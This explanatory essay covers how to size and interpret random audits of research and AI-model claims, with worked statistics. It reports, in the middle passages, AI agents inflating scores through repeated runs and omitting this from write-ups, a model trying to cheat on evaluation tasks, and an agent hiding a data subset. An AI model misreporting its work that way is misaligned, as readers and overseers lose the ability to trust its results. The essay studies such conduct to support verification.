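# Auditing a sample of research and model claims: how many to check, which ones, and what the results show

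## Why check a sample of claims, and what an audit can do

An audit of research claims is a thorough check of some of the results that a conference, journal, funder or leaderboard has received, when there are too many to check them all this way. The auditor examines the raw data, logs or code behind the published text, or reruns the experiment, to find out whether the result holds. For the remaining results, the evaluator relies on evidence that takes less work to get, such as a reviewer's opinion or the author's word. Tax offices have long worked this way. Scientists and journal editors have argued since at least the 1980s about whether research should do the same, and the argument has become more urgent now that AI systems can produce papers and the results in them at very little cost.

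### A venue with 1,000 papers and 50 audits

Suppose a venue accepts 1,000 papers. Each paper makes one main claim, meaning one checkable statement such as "method A scores 71% on test B". One hundred of these claims (10%) are wrong, but the venue doesn't know this. It has money for 50 audits. An audit is a costly check of one claim against evidence good enough to settle it. The audit sample, n, is the number of claims audited, which is 50 here. The audit rate, q, is the share of all claims audited, which is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. If the venue picks papers at random, each author also has a 5% chance of being audited.

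Each of the 1,000 claims also has a proxy score, a judgement that is easy enough for a venue to make about every claim. It may be a reviewer's mark, a self-reported result, or a grade from an AI judge. Venues use proxy scores because they usually carry some information, but that information can be quite indirect. STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and for its 2027 edition it asks authors to submit a talk of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without weighing the paper's technical merits. A muddled talk may well be a sign that the authors do not understand their own proof, but it does not settle whether the proof is correct.

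Another signal that takes little effort to check is who the authors are. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, is limiting submissions that come without a qualified reviewer. In the previous year, papers in this group that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Authorship therefore helps predict acceptance on average. But the organisers add that many papers in the group were excellent and were accepted, and a rule based on averages will treat those authors unfairly.

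Authors can also learn to produce whatever the proxy rewards. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, another large machine-learning conference, in which an AI assistant helped authors through a checklist of good practice. Compliance improved, but authors could also satisfy the assistant with made-up justifications.

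Ordinary peer review is only a proxy for checking a study's claims. Reviewers may have the expertise to judge a study, but they seldom have time to go through its findings exhaustively, and they see only the data that the authors choose to disclose. The medical journal *The Lancet* once published a study suggesting that common painkillers could protect against oral cancer, and the study turned out to be entirely fabricated. In *Fraud*, Gallagher quotes the journal's editor, Richard Horton, responding that peer review is good at picking up poorly designed studies but is not meant to catch fabricated research. A competent fabricator will describe a well-designed study, so someone has to ask for the patient records to discover that there are none.

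The other extreme is a full check, in which the venue audits all 1,000 claims. That would make proxy scores unnecessary, but it would take 20 times the resources the venue has. You et al. call this ratio verification pressure: the number of claims arriving, times the resources needed to get decisive evidence on one of them, divided by the capacity for producing such evidence. A community can in principle check everything when the ratio is at or below one, but this venue's ratio is 20, so it has to choose which claims to audit.

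### Three jobs for the same 50 audits

The venue might audit claims to measure how many are wrong, to deter authors from submitting false or careless ones, or to repair its scores by replacing proxies with verified results. Even if we assume for now that an audit always reaches the right answer, how useful 50 audits are depends heavily on the purpose.

The precision of an estimated error rate depends on the number of audits. If 10% of claims are wrong, a venue that audits 50 randomly chosen papers will find about 5 wrong claims. Roughly nine times in ten it will find between 2 and 8, giving an estimated error rate between 4% and 16%. This estimate is rough, but it would be no rougher at a venue with 100,000 papers, for the same reason that a pollster needs about as many respondents in a small country as in a large one.

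Deterrence works differently, because an author deciding whether to skip a control experiment cares about the chance that their own paper will be audited, not the total number of audits. At the venue with 1,000 papers, 50 audits make that chance 1 in 20. With 100,000 papers, the same 50 audits make it 1 in 2,000, and few people would change their habits over that unless the penalty were enormous.

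Repair requires the most audits of the three. If a venue audits 50 of its 1,000 papers at random, it gets 50 reliable scores but misses about 95 of the 100 wrong claims. To find 90 of them, it would need about 900 audits. You et al. use "truth-coupling" for the correlation between a venue's scores and the true quality of its papers, and in their formula, auditing 5% of papers hardly raises it above its level with no audits. The 50 results are of some help with the other 950 papers because they show whether reviewers tend to score too high and by how much. However, correcting for this bias improves averages more than the verdict on any single paper.

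The three purposes can also conflict. If the venue uses its 50 audits on the papers that look most suspicious, it will probably catch more than 5 wrong claims, which helps with repair. But measurement suffers, because the share of wrong claims in suspicious papers is a poor guide to the share in the rest, so the venue learns much less about how common wrong claims are overall.

### More claims, and no more checkers

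STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gave 1,200 to 1,600 as a reasonable expectation for 2027, or perhaps many more without measures such as a limit of five papers per author. STOC has since posted a public list of 1,665 submissions. By the STOC committee's count, ICLR submissions grew faster, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

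Suppose a committee could thoroughly check 50 STOC submissions a year. That would have been about 6% of submissions in 2026, and it is 3% for 2027. The committee could estimate the error rate about as precisely as before, but each author's chance of an audit would fall by half, as would the share of scores that an audit had confirmed. At ICLR, 50 checks would now reach one submission in 1,200. A venue that keeps its number of audits fixed while submissions grow can therefore keep publishing a respectable-looking error rate while its audits become a weaker deterrent.

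Venues are already struggling to provide even ordinary peer review. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports that scholars have accused leading conferences of taking a "guillotine" to papers, while organisers reply that they had to cull some submissions because of an influx of poorly written AI-generated work. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reproduces a letter in which a journal rejected a paper without review because its reviewing capacity had not kept pace with a dramatic increase in submissions.

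The STOC committee worries that AI tools now help people make progress on important open problems, or solve them, without understanding the problem or the field around it. This may be harder to deal with than poor writing. Many of these results may be correct, but a venue can no longer take a polished paper on a hard problem as a sign that somebody competent spent months on the argument.

AI systems' accounts of their own research show what can go wrong when nobody checks the work behind them. *Can AI automate AI R&amp;D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Their methods were compared with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved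 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for the extra training time it needed. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. When they made little progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which would eventually produce a better score by chance. In the transcripts, each model recognised that this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some of the measures, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, and they leave open how far the omissions were deliberate, though this makes little difference to a reader who has only the write-up. The decisive evidence was in the transcripts, and the researchers ended up checking every result, which was possible because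 there were only a few. Two models on one task also provide little basis for estimating a general error rate, so the experiment is better evidence that such write-ups need checking than of how often they mislead.

Scores on standard tests raise a similar problem. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

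The capacity to check claims can grow along with the supply of claims. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, agrees that conference-quality papers written almost entirely by AI are becoming more frequent, but argues that AI tools can also make reviewing faster and better. You and colleagues recommend putting effort into tools that check evidence. They warn against tools that predict a human reviewer's score, because these produce more proxy scores without any more checking. If the resources needed for each audit fell as fast as the number of claims rose, the audit rate would stay the same.

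It is hard to say whether checking claims will get easier, because much of the work stays the same however fluent the writing is. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe a reader who tries to verify the main claims of a report that an AI research agent wrote in minutes. Reading the report is quick, but it takes much longer to trace which passage in which source supports which sentence, and to find what the agent left out. They expect this tracing to become the bottleneck as research gets easier to generate, and they want developers to build agents that record the link between each claim and its evidence as they go.

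### Rennie's proposal and the tax inspector

The idea of auditing research at random developed during an American dispute over scientific fraud. In 1988 Drummond Rennie, deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, suggested that groups of journal editors audit submitted papers at random. According to Mervis's *Random Audits Of Raw Data?*, Rennie thought fraud was uncommon and resented having to discuss it in public, but he saw that Congress was increasingly worried about public money going to dishonest scientists, and he believed the first step towards an answer was to collect data. Stewart and Feder had already made a similar recommendation in *The integrity of the scientific literature*. They examined publications by John Darsee's co-authors after Darsee, a heart researcher, had fabricated data, and found frequent lapses, from careless errors to misleading statements.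 They called for a study of randomly chosen papers to learn how common such lapses were.

Others resisted audits. Davis wrote *Fraud* after Congress had suggested an Office of Scientific Integrity that would audit laboratory records at random. Davis held that all of science rests on communal trust and thought there were good reasons to oppose audits strenuously, but granted that they would replace mere impressions of the size of the problem with hard facts. Impressions were all that anyone had. Congress believed that fraud was growing rapidly, Davis saw no clear evidence of a substantial increase, and Rennie thought it was rare. They could have learned a good deal about whose view was closest from a modest random sample.

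Another argument for audits, besides measurement, is deterrence, and it usually comes with a comparison to tax. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, observe that random audits work in areas where complete checking is impossible, such as income tax and drink-driving. A tax office inspects a small share of returns and relies on the chance of inspection to keep other taxpayers reasonably honest. Barnett and colleagues want audits to have the same effect on laboratories, and say they do not see them as a way to catch fraudsters. In their simulation, auditing about 2% of papers was usually enough to stop quality from declining, though they caution that this is weak evidence of what would happen in the real world. They also quote Edward Huth, then editor of the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, who thought scientists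 would willingly accept random government audits in exchange for eligibility for federal grants.

The comparison with tax audits is weaker in two ways. A tax office can fine people, but a journal or funder has to decide what the penalty for a failed audit will be. Barnett and colleagues suspect that damage to a laboratory's reputation might be penalty enough, but that is a guess about how scientists would behave. A tax inspector also has receipts and bank records that usually settle the question, and the equivalent in research is less obvious. The auditors Barnett and colleagues propose would spend a month or more examining how a laboratory reached its results, but would not rerun any experiments because that would take too long.

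## Deciding what counts as a claim and how to check it

Before its first audit, a venue has to decide what counts as a claim and what evidence would settle one. The choice of what to count can make the reported error rate several times higher or lower.

### Listing the claims

Results from a benchmark called *Into the Unknown* show how much the failure rate can depend on the unit being counted. Nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers to the same 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences. An AI judge then marked the 135 results against integrity criteria, such as whether the code matches the described method. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the judge's individual marks. Only 469 of the 2,376 marks (20%) were fails, but 114 of the 135 papers (84%) failed because a paper had to meet every criterion to pass. Every agent had at least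 four failing papers, so none would pass if the unit were an agent's whole output, which is the nearest equivalent to auditing a laboratory.

| Unit | Number checked | Number failing | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's whole output | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| A paper | 135 | 114 | 84% |
| A single criterion | 2,376 | 469 | 20% |

Larger units fail more often because they contain more things that can go wrong. The judge applied about 18 criteria to each paper. At a 20% failure rate per criterion, only about 3 of the 135 papers would have passed if failures were independent. Instead, 21 passed, because some agents were much more reliable than others. An OpenAI agent called astra-6 passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none.

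All three rates are correct, but they suit different purposes. Someone reusing a single number cares about the rate per number, while a funder deciding whether to renew a laboratory's grant may care about the laboratory's whole output. A venue accepts or rejects papers, so the paper is its natural unit, but it then needs a rule for which mistakes make a paper wrong. Without that rule, auditors who look harder will report higher error rates, since most long papers contain a mistake somewhere.

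The venue with 1,000 papers avoids this problem by auditing one main claim per paper. Pinning down that claim takes some work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, uses the least expensive experiment that still supports each paper's central claim. Before any agent starts, it fixes the configuration, the metric, the reported value, the data that value covers and the score that counts as success. For a paper on tuning vision-language models, the target is 79.42% accuracy on the test set of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, with a specified model and 16 training examples per class. A vaguer claim, such as "the method works well on satellite images", would have been much harder to refute. A leaderboard entry needs the same detail, because a score of 71% means little without the version of the test,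 the settings and the number of attempts.

A venue that audits only main claims learns little about the rest of each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a possible example in the work of opus-5.5, an Anthropic agent. The judge checked only two or three headline numbers per paper, and it rated the agent's integrity almost as highly as that of sol-5.6, an OpenAI agent. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their own software on all the numbers in the papers, it could trace 63% of sol-5.6's and only 14% of opus-5.5's. They suspect that opus-5.5 gets its headline numbers right and is less careful with the others, but they would need to check a sample of its numbers by hand to confirm this.

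*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends freezing the list of claims before running any checking tool, so that nobody can quietly swap a claim for an easier one. It also recommends dealing with ambiguous claims at this stage. For example, "The largest value is 0.37" could refer to an exact value or a rounded one. If one reading might be true and the other false, auditors check both as separate claims.

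### From the log file to an independent replication

The venue also has to decide how thoroughly to check each claim. The options, roughly from least to most work, are to trace a number to the experiment's log, rerun the original code, rerun it with new random seeds, or ask someone else to replicate the result independently.

Searching a paper's result files for a reported number is easy but nearly useless by itself, because the files can contain thousands of numbers, some of which may match by chance. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that lacked proper support. One paper reported an encoder result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, and the best match was a configuration setting. Another paper gave a multiplier of 1.57, which matched a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

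Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker therefore also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on the matching value in the file. It repeats the comparison with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the same number. It certifies the original only if the words match well enough and better than they do for any decoy. To test the checker, annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Excluding settings and extraction errors, 211 were real claims, and 53 of those lacked support. Only 6 of the 53 were missing from the agents' files. The other 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run, such as a standard deviation presented as a mean. The checker certified 85 numbers, 78 of which were traceable.

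A successful trace shows that the recorded experiment produced the number, but the code may still not do what the paper describes, and the researchers may have run it 20 times and kept the best result.

Rerunning the code can confirm that it produces the reported number. But if the code has a bug, or if the test answers have leaked into the training data, the rerun will produce the same misleading number. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 96 AI-written reports and their code repositories, using AI models to suggest possible problems and checking these by hand. They reproduced the reported numbers in 33 cases, but in 8 of the 33 the code did not match the report. One of the 96 reports credited an improvement to a statistical technique that the evaluation code did not use.

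A random seed fixes the chance elements of an experiment, such as the starting weights of a neural network, so rerunning the experiment with new seeds helps show whether a result depended on luck. New seeds would probably have exposed the scores that Owen and Bye's AI agents inflated through repeated runs. But chance variation makes it hard to interpret a result that doesn't match the original. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance, and Salunkhe and colleagues cannot separate the agents' errors from differences in seeds and hardware. Using several seeds and setting the tolerance in advance is therefore better.

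In an **independent replication**, someone else rebuilds the experiment from the paper, ideally with new data. Success is strong evidence for the claim, because a bug in the authors' code can't carry over. Failure is weaker evidence against it, because the replicators may have made the mistake themselves. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code, but the other 93 were not necessarily wrong.

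Caution is especially important when AI agents do the replicating. RECLAIM's best agent reproduced 41% of papers that had released code, data and trained weights. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it had to write the code. An AI auditor graded each attempt from 0 to 10 based on the attempt's logs and outputs, and treated the agent's report as unverified. A score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction, and a 6 or 7 as a partial result. An attempt scored zero if the agent copied the number from the paper or typed it into the code. The agents claimed 128 successes in total and the auditor counted 73 reproductions, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 and the auditor counted 27.

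At every level, what the auditor checks may also differ from what the author claimed. Eigner and colleagues explain this by separating the claim (what the author wrote), the artefact (what the auditor runs) and the verdict (the outcome). A proof checker such as Lean can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the author's theorem. Eigner and colleagues cite a formal proof with m+5 derivatives in place of m+4, and another in which "odd" had become "prime". They suggest translating each artefact literally back into a sentence and comparing it with the claim. They also suggest changing a condition that ought to matter and running the check again, because a check that still passes wasn't testing that condition.

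### The cost of settling a claim

You and colleagues combine the cost of a check with its decisiveness in a single quantity, the effective verification cost:

C = c / κ

Here c is the cost of the check, and κ (kappa), which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how decisive the evidence is. A major proof may take experts months to check, but κ is close to 1, so C is only slightly higher than c. A noisy experiment can take as long to check and still leave the question open. A simulation may need few resources to run, but its effective cost C can still be high if the simulator leaves out the mechanism that matters.

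It isn't obvious how to measure κ, but one workable reading is the share of checks that settle the question. RECLAIM's runs cost $12.21 each on average. Of the 396 runs that started, 73 ended in a confirmed reproduction. If we assume the others settled nothing, κ is 73/396, or about 0.18, and the effective cost is about $66 per settled claim.

On this reading, the venue's 50 audits settle 50 claims only if κ is 1. If κ is 0.5, they settle 25, and the verification pressure doubles from 20 to 40. A more expensive check can also cost less per settled claim. If one check has a κ of 0.2 and another costs three times as much but has a κ of 0.9, the second costs a third less for each claim it settles.

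Authors can improve both parts of the formula by keeping good logs, which reduce the time auditors need and make them more likely to reach a definite answer. Rasheed and colleagues include audit effort among their four measures of how auditable a report is.

### What the auditor needs to see

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) measured how much logs and code help. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out and write up machine-learning research. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which the systems classified sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. They checked both systems for four faults: choosing favourable benchmarks, training on test data, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

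Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) also found undisclosed changes to the data. In one run described in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, the preprint of the same study, they had secretly flipped 30% of the test labels. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored about 70%, but Agent Laboratory reported 71%. Its code used only a subset of the data, which its paper did not mention.

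In their main test of auditing, Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor a balanced set of faulty and sound examples. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The preprint had reported a similar increase, from 51% to 74%.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, found an even larger difference. They took 50 claims from their AI research agent's work on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. They scored the auditor by F1, which is close to 1 only if the auditor finds most of the altered claims and raises few false alarms. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the full record of the research and 0.268 with only the report.

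Records also have to be easy to search. When auditors worked from the records of another research agent, Kosmos, only three of six noticed that a figure for data coverage had gone up from 44.3% to 58.7%. The relevant summary only pointed to another file, which contained the true value. Queen and colleagues also gave human reviewers an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The groups were very small, but the four reviewers with an AI audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the four with only the paper and code found 0.25.

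These experiments are probably easier than real audits. Queen and colleagues altered claims to contradict the research record, so an auditor could find them by careful comparison, without judging whether the research was sound. In both AI tests, half of the examples were faulty, while the venue expects only 10% of its claims to be wrong. Suppose Luo and colleagues' auditor is 81.5% accurate on both wrong and correct claims. If it audited all 1,000 papers, it would flag about 82 of the 100 wrong claims and about 167 of the 900 correct ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

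### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

The share of claims that fail an audit is therefore not the share that are wrong. To get from one to the other, a venue needs to know its auditor's sensitivity, which is the chance that an audit catches a wrong claim, and its false-alarm rate, which is the chance that an audit fails a right one. The failures it observes are a mixture:

observed failure rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

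Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed failure rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose that 6 of the venue's 50 audits fail, or 12%, and that the auditor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. At that rate, about 93 of the venue's 1,000 papers would have wrong claims. If the auditor checked them all, it would catch about 75 of the wrong claims and fail about 45 right ones, for a total of 120, or 12%. The correction gives a better estimate of the overall rate, but it can't be used to tell which 45 of the 120 failed claims are right.

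When wrong claims are rare, the false-alarm rate matters a great deal, because the auditor has many right claims to fail by mistake. If that rate were 10% instead of 5%, the observed failure rate of 12% would correct to 2.9% instead of 9.3%. Cutting the sensitivity from 80% to 60% has a smaller effect, raising the estimate from 9.3% to 12.7%. If the false-alarm rate is higher than the observed failure rate, the formula gives a negative number, which means the sample had unusually few failures by chance or someone misestimated the auditor's error rates.

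Shen and colleagues' results show how misleading an uncorrected rate can be. Their hand-checked audit found a mismatch between report and code in 28 of the 96 repositories, or 29%. They also had three AI auditors look for mismatches, all based on the same model, GPT-5.4. Their accuracy figures imply the following counts:

| Auditor | Mismatches caught (of 28) | Sound repositories flagged (of 68) | Observed failure rate |
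|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent, Shen and colleagues' own system | 23 | 16 | 41% |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 19 | 47 | 69% |
| Static-Audit, adapted from Luo and colleagues' framework | 28 | 66 | 98% |

Static-Audit caught every mismatch, but only by flagging almost every repository, and Luo and colleagues had not designed their framework for this task. The formula corrects ReAgent's 41% back to 29%, which is guaranteed when the auditor's error rates come from the same repositories. It doesn't work for Codex, which flagged 68% of the mismatched repositories and 69% of the sound ones. Codex's verdicts therefore contained almost no information about which repositories had a mismatch, and the formula would divide by nearly zero.

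To measure an auditor's error rates, a venue needs some claims that it already knows to be true or false. It can plant errors, as Queen and colleagues did, though these may be easier to find than natural ones. Or it can use back-checks, in which a second person repeats some of the audits, including audits of claims that passed, though the second person will make some mistakes too. The venue has to measure the error rates again whenever it changes auditors. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge mark 30 papers from *Into the Unknown*, the second judge passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6.

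### Recording what could not be verified

Auditors may be unable to verify some of the claims they sample. Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories and excluded 92 as unverifiable. In 79 cases a dataset or trained model was unavailable, in 10 the source code was missing, and in 3 there was no report. The mismatch rate among the remaining 96 was 29%. Across all 188, it would have been 64% if every excluded repository were counted as a mismatch and 15% if all were counted as sound. The 29% figure is a fair estimate for the whole collection only if the excluded repositories resemble the rest. Shen and colleagues warn that they may not, and apply their rates only to the repositories they could audit. A venue with unverifiable claims should publish their number next to its error rate so that readers can work out the range.

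Evidence can be missing for innocent reasons. In one repository, the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could not run the full method. It measured an image-quality score of 30.66, compared with 32.24 in the report, and recorded the result as "blocked" rather than as a mismatch.

An auditor may also fail to settle a claim even when the evidence exists. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker left 126 of the hand-labelled claims uncertified, and 80 of these were traceable. Anyone who treated "not certified" as "false" would have wrongly rejected those 80 along with the 46 unsupported ones. The checker often missed a traceable number because the sentence contained several others, which weakened the match between the text and the file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore want a person to review the uncertified numbers. Eigner and colleagues likewise keep "undecided"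 as a separate verdict for cases where nobody can establish that a check addressed the author's claim.

A venue can still require data and logs as a condition of acceptance, and penalise authors who don't supply them, without recording their claims as false. If missing files had no consequences, an author with a false result would have a good reason to withhold them.

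## How many claims to audit to estimate an error rate

Once a venue has decided what counts as a claim and how to check one, it can work out how many papers to audit. The formulas below assume that it picks papers at random, each with the same chance of being picked. If some papers are more likely to be picked than others, the venue has to weight the results accordingly. Except where noted, the formulas also assume that the auditor is always right.

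### The margin of error

If a share p of n audited papers are wrong, the textbook 95% interval for the error rate among all the papers is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This formula leaves out the size of the pool, which affects the margin only through the finite population correction. The correction multiplies the margin by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the number of papers in the pool and n is the number audited. It applies because the venue never audits the same paper twice, so each audit leaves fewer papers unchecked. If the venue audits every paper, the margin falls to zero, but for 50 audits out of 1,000 the correction is 0.975, which makes almost no difference.

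The table shows the margins when 10% of the audited papers are wrong.

| Papers in the pool | Margin with 50 audits | Margin when auditing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±8.1 points | ±8.1 points (50 audits) |
| 10,000 | ±8.3 points | ±2.6 points (500 audits) |
| 100,000 | ±8.3 points | ±0.8 points (5,000 audits) |

Readers therefore need the number of audits, not just the percentage audited, to judge how precise an estimate is. Auditing 5% of papers can give a margin of error of 8 points or of less than 1 point, depending on how many papers were audited.

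To plan an audit, the venue can choose the margin E that it wants and solve for the number of audits:

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

A venue with no estimate of its error rate should plan for p = 50%, because the margin of error is widest when half the papers are wrong. A margin of ±5 points then takes n₀ = 385 audits from a very large pool. For a pool of N papers, the finite population correction reduces this to n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N), which is 278 for 1,000 papers. The required sample levels off quickly as the pool grows. A sample-size table from Los Angeles County gives 80 for a pool of 100, 278 for 1,000, 370 for 10,000 and 384 for a million.

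A venue that expects about 10% of its papers to be wrong needs fewer audits for the same margin of ±5 points. It would take 139 audits from a very large pool, or 122 from a pool of 1,000. The margin will be wider than planned if the 10% guess is too low. If 30% of the papers turned out to be wrong, the 122 audits would give a margin of almost 8 points. Halving the margin in a large pool takes four times as many audits.

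The venue in the running example can audit only 50 papers. Suppose it finds that 5 are wrong. The textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 1.7% to 18.3%, but it is unreliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmark results with known success rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 5 wrong papers in 50, the Wilson interval is 4.3% to 21.4%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is usually wider than necessary, is 3.3% to 21.8%.

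So between about 30 and 220 of the 1,000 papers are probably wrong. That would reassure someone who feared that half the papers were wrong, but the venue still couldn't tell a 5% error rate from a 20% one.

An imperfect auditor widens the interval further. In the earlier example, 6 of 50 audits failed, and correcting for the auditor's mistakes gave an estimated error rate of 9.3%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 6 in 50 is 4.5% to 24.3%. Applying the same correction to both ends gives 0% to 26%, and even this assumes the venue knows its auditor's error rates exactly.

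### What a clean sample shows

If all 50 audited papers pass, the textbook formula gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the error rate. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this is wrong, because a small sample can easily miss errors.

A better approach is to calculate the highest error rate that would still give a 5% chance of finding no errors in the sample. If a share p of papers are wrong, the chance that n audits find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of about 3/n. For 50 audits the limit is 6% (5.8% without the approximation), so nearly 60 of the 1,000 papers could be wrong and the audits would still find no errors about one time in 20. It takes 300 audits with no errors to lower the limit to 1%.

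The 3/n rule gives only an upper limit. Software that computes a two-sided 95% interval will report a slightly higher upper limit, 7.1% after 50 audits that find no errors. The limit also rises if the auditor misses errors. If the auditor catches 80% of them, the 3/n limit after 50 such audits is about 7% instead of 6%.

### Sampling to find at least one wrong claim

Sometimes a venue does not need an estimate and only wants to know whether there is a problem at all. It can turn the same equation round and ask how many audits give it a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong paper:

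n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 10% of a venue's papers are wrong, auditing 29 at random gives it about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong paper. If 1% are wrong, it needs 299 audits from a very large pool for the same chance. With only 50 audits, the chance falls to about 40%.

In a pool of 1,000, a 1% error rate means exactly 10 wrong papers, and 258 audits suffice. A good approximation for a pool of N papers with D wrong ones is:

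n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

When D is very small, the share audited starts to matter. If one paper out of 1,000 is wrong, the chance of finding it equals the share audited, so the venue would have to audit 950 papers to have a 95% chance. Random sampling is therefore a very poor way to find one fraudulent paper, though it is good at detecting widespread problems.

If the auditor catches only 80% of errors, the number of audits needed rises from 299 to 373. An auditor who wrongly fails 5% of correct papers would fail about 15 of them in 299 audits, so a failed audit is weak evidence of a problem until someone has repeated it.

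### Looking early and stopping at will

Audits are expensive, so a venue will be tempted to look at the results as they come in and stop when they seem clear enough. If it does, an ordinary confidence interval can miss the true error rate far more often than its stated confidence level implies.

Suppose that exactly 10% of the papers in a large pool are wrong, and the venue wants to announce with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. It could do so after 29 audits with no errors, 46 with at most one, 61 with at most two, or 76 with at most three. If it commits to one of these plans, its chance of a false announcement is at most 5%. But if it starts with the first plan, extends the audit to the next each time one fails, and stops as soon as one succeeds, its chance of a false announcement across the four attempts is just over 10%. With an unlimited supply of papers, a venue that kept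 extending the audit this way would eventually make the false announcement.

One remedy is to schedule the looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them, for example 1% for each of five looks. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) uses this approach to enlarge a sample in stages and notes that sequential methods can do better.

A more flexible remedy is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each audit. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true value, so the venue can look at the results whenever it likes and stop for any reason. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, build one for a pool of known size. For the venue, their method starts by giving some weight to every possible number of wrong papers, from 0 to 1,000. After each audit, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the numbers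 that fit the results. A number drops out of the interval when its weight has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value.

This works because, for the true number, the starting weight divided by the current weight begins at 1, and the expected value of this ratio stays at 1 however many audits follow. Such a ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The guarantee holds even if the starting weights were a bad guess, though the intervals will be wider.

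Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate the method with an urn of 650 green balls and 350 red ones. In one run, they could conclude after 61 draws that most of the balls were green, and after 260 that more than 550 were. Being able to stop at any time makes the interval somewhat wider. If 5 of 50 audited papers are wrong, the method with equal starting weights gives an interval of about 2% to 28%, compared with 3% to 22% for a venue that committed in advance to 50 audits. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) applies confidence sequences to financial records, and *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) applies them to evaluations that combine an AI judge with human audits.

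Picking the best of many results creates a similar problem, even if you look only once. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studies charts of how a model's accuracy rises as it generates more answers per question and keeps the one that scores best. Plotting 64 points for 100 questions takes 6,400 answers. But people use such a chart to choose one of the points, so the intervals have to hold for all 64 at once. Estimating all 64 to within about 3 percentage points takes 192,000 answers with a standard method, while the paper's method needed 79,133.

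### Election audits

The best-established audits that stop early are risk-limiting audits of elections. Officials hand-check randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot and correct the result if it was wrong. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong outcome.

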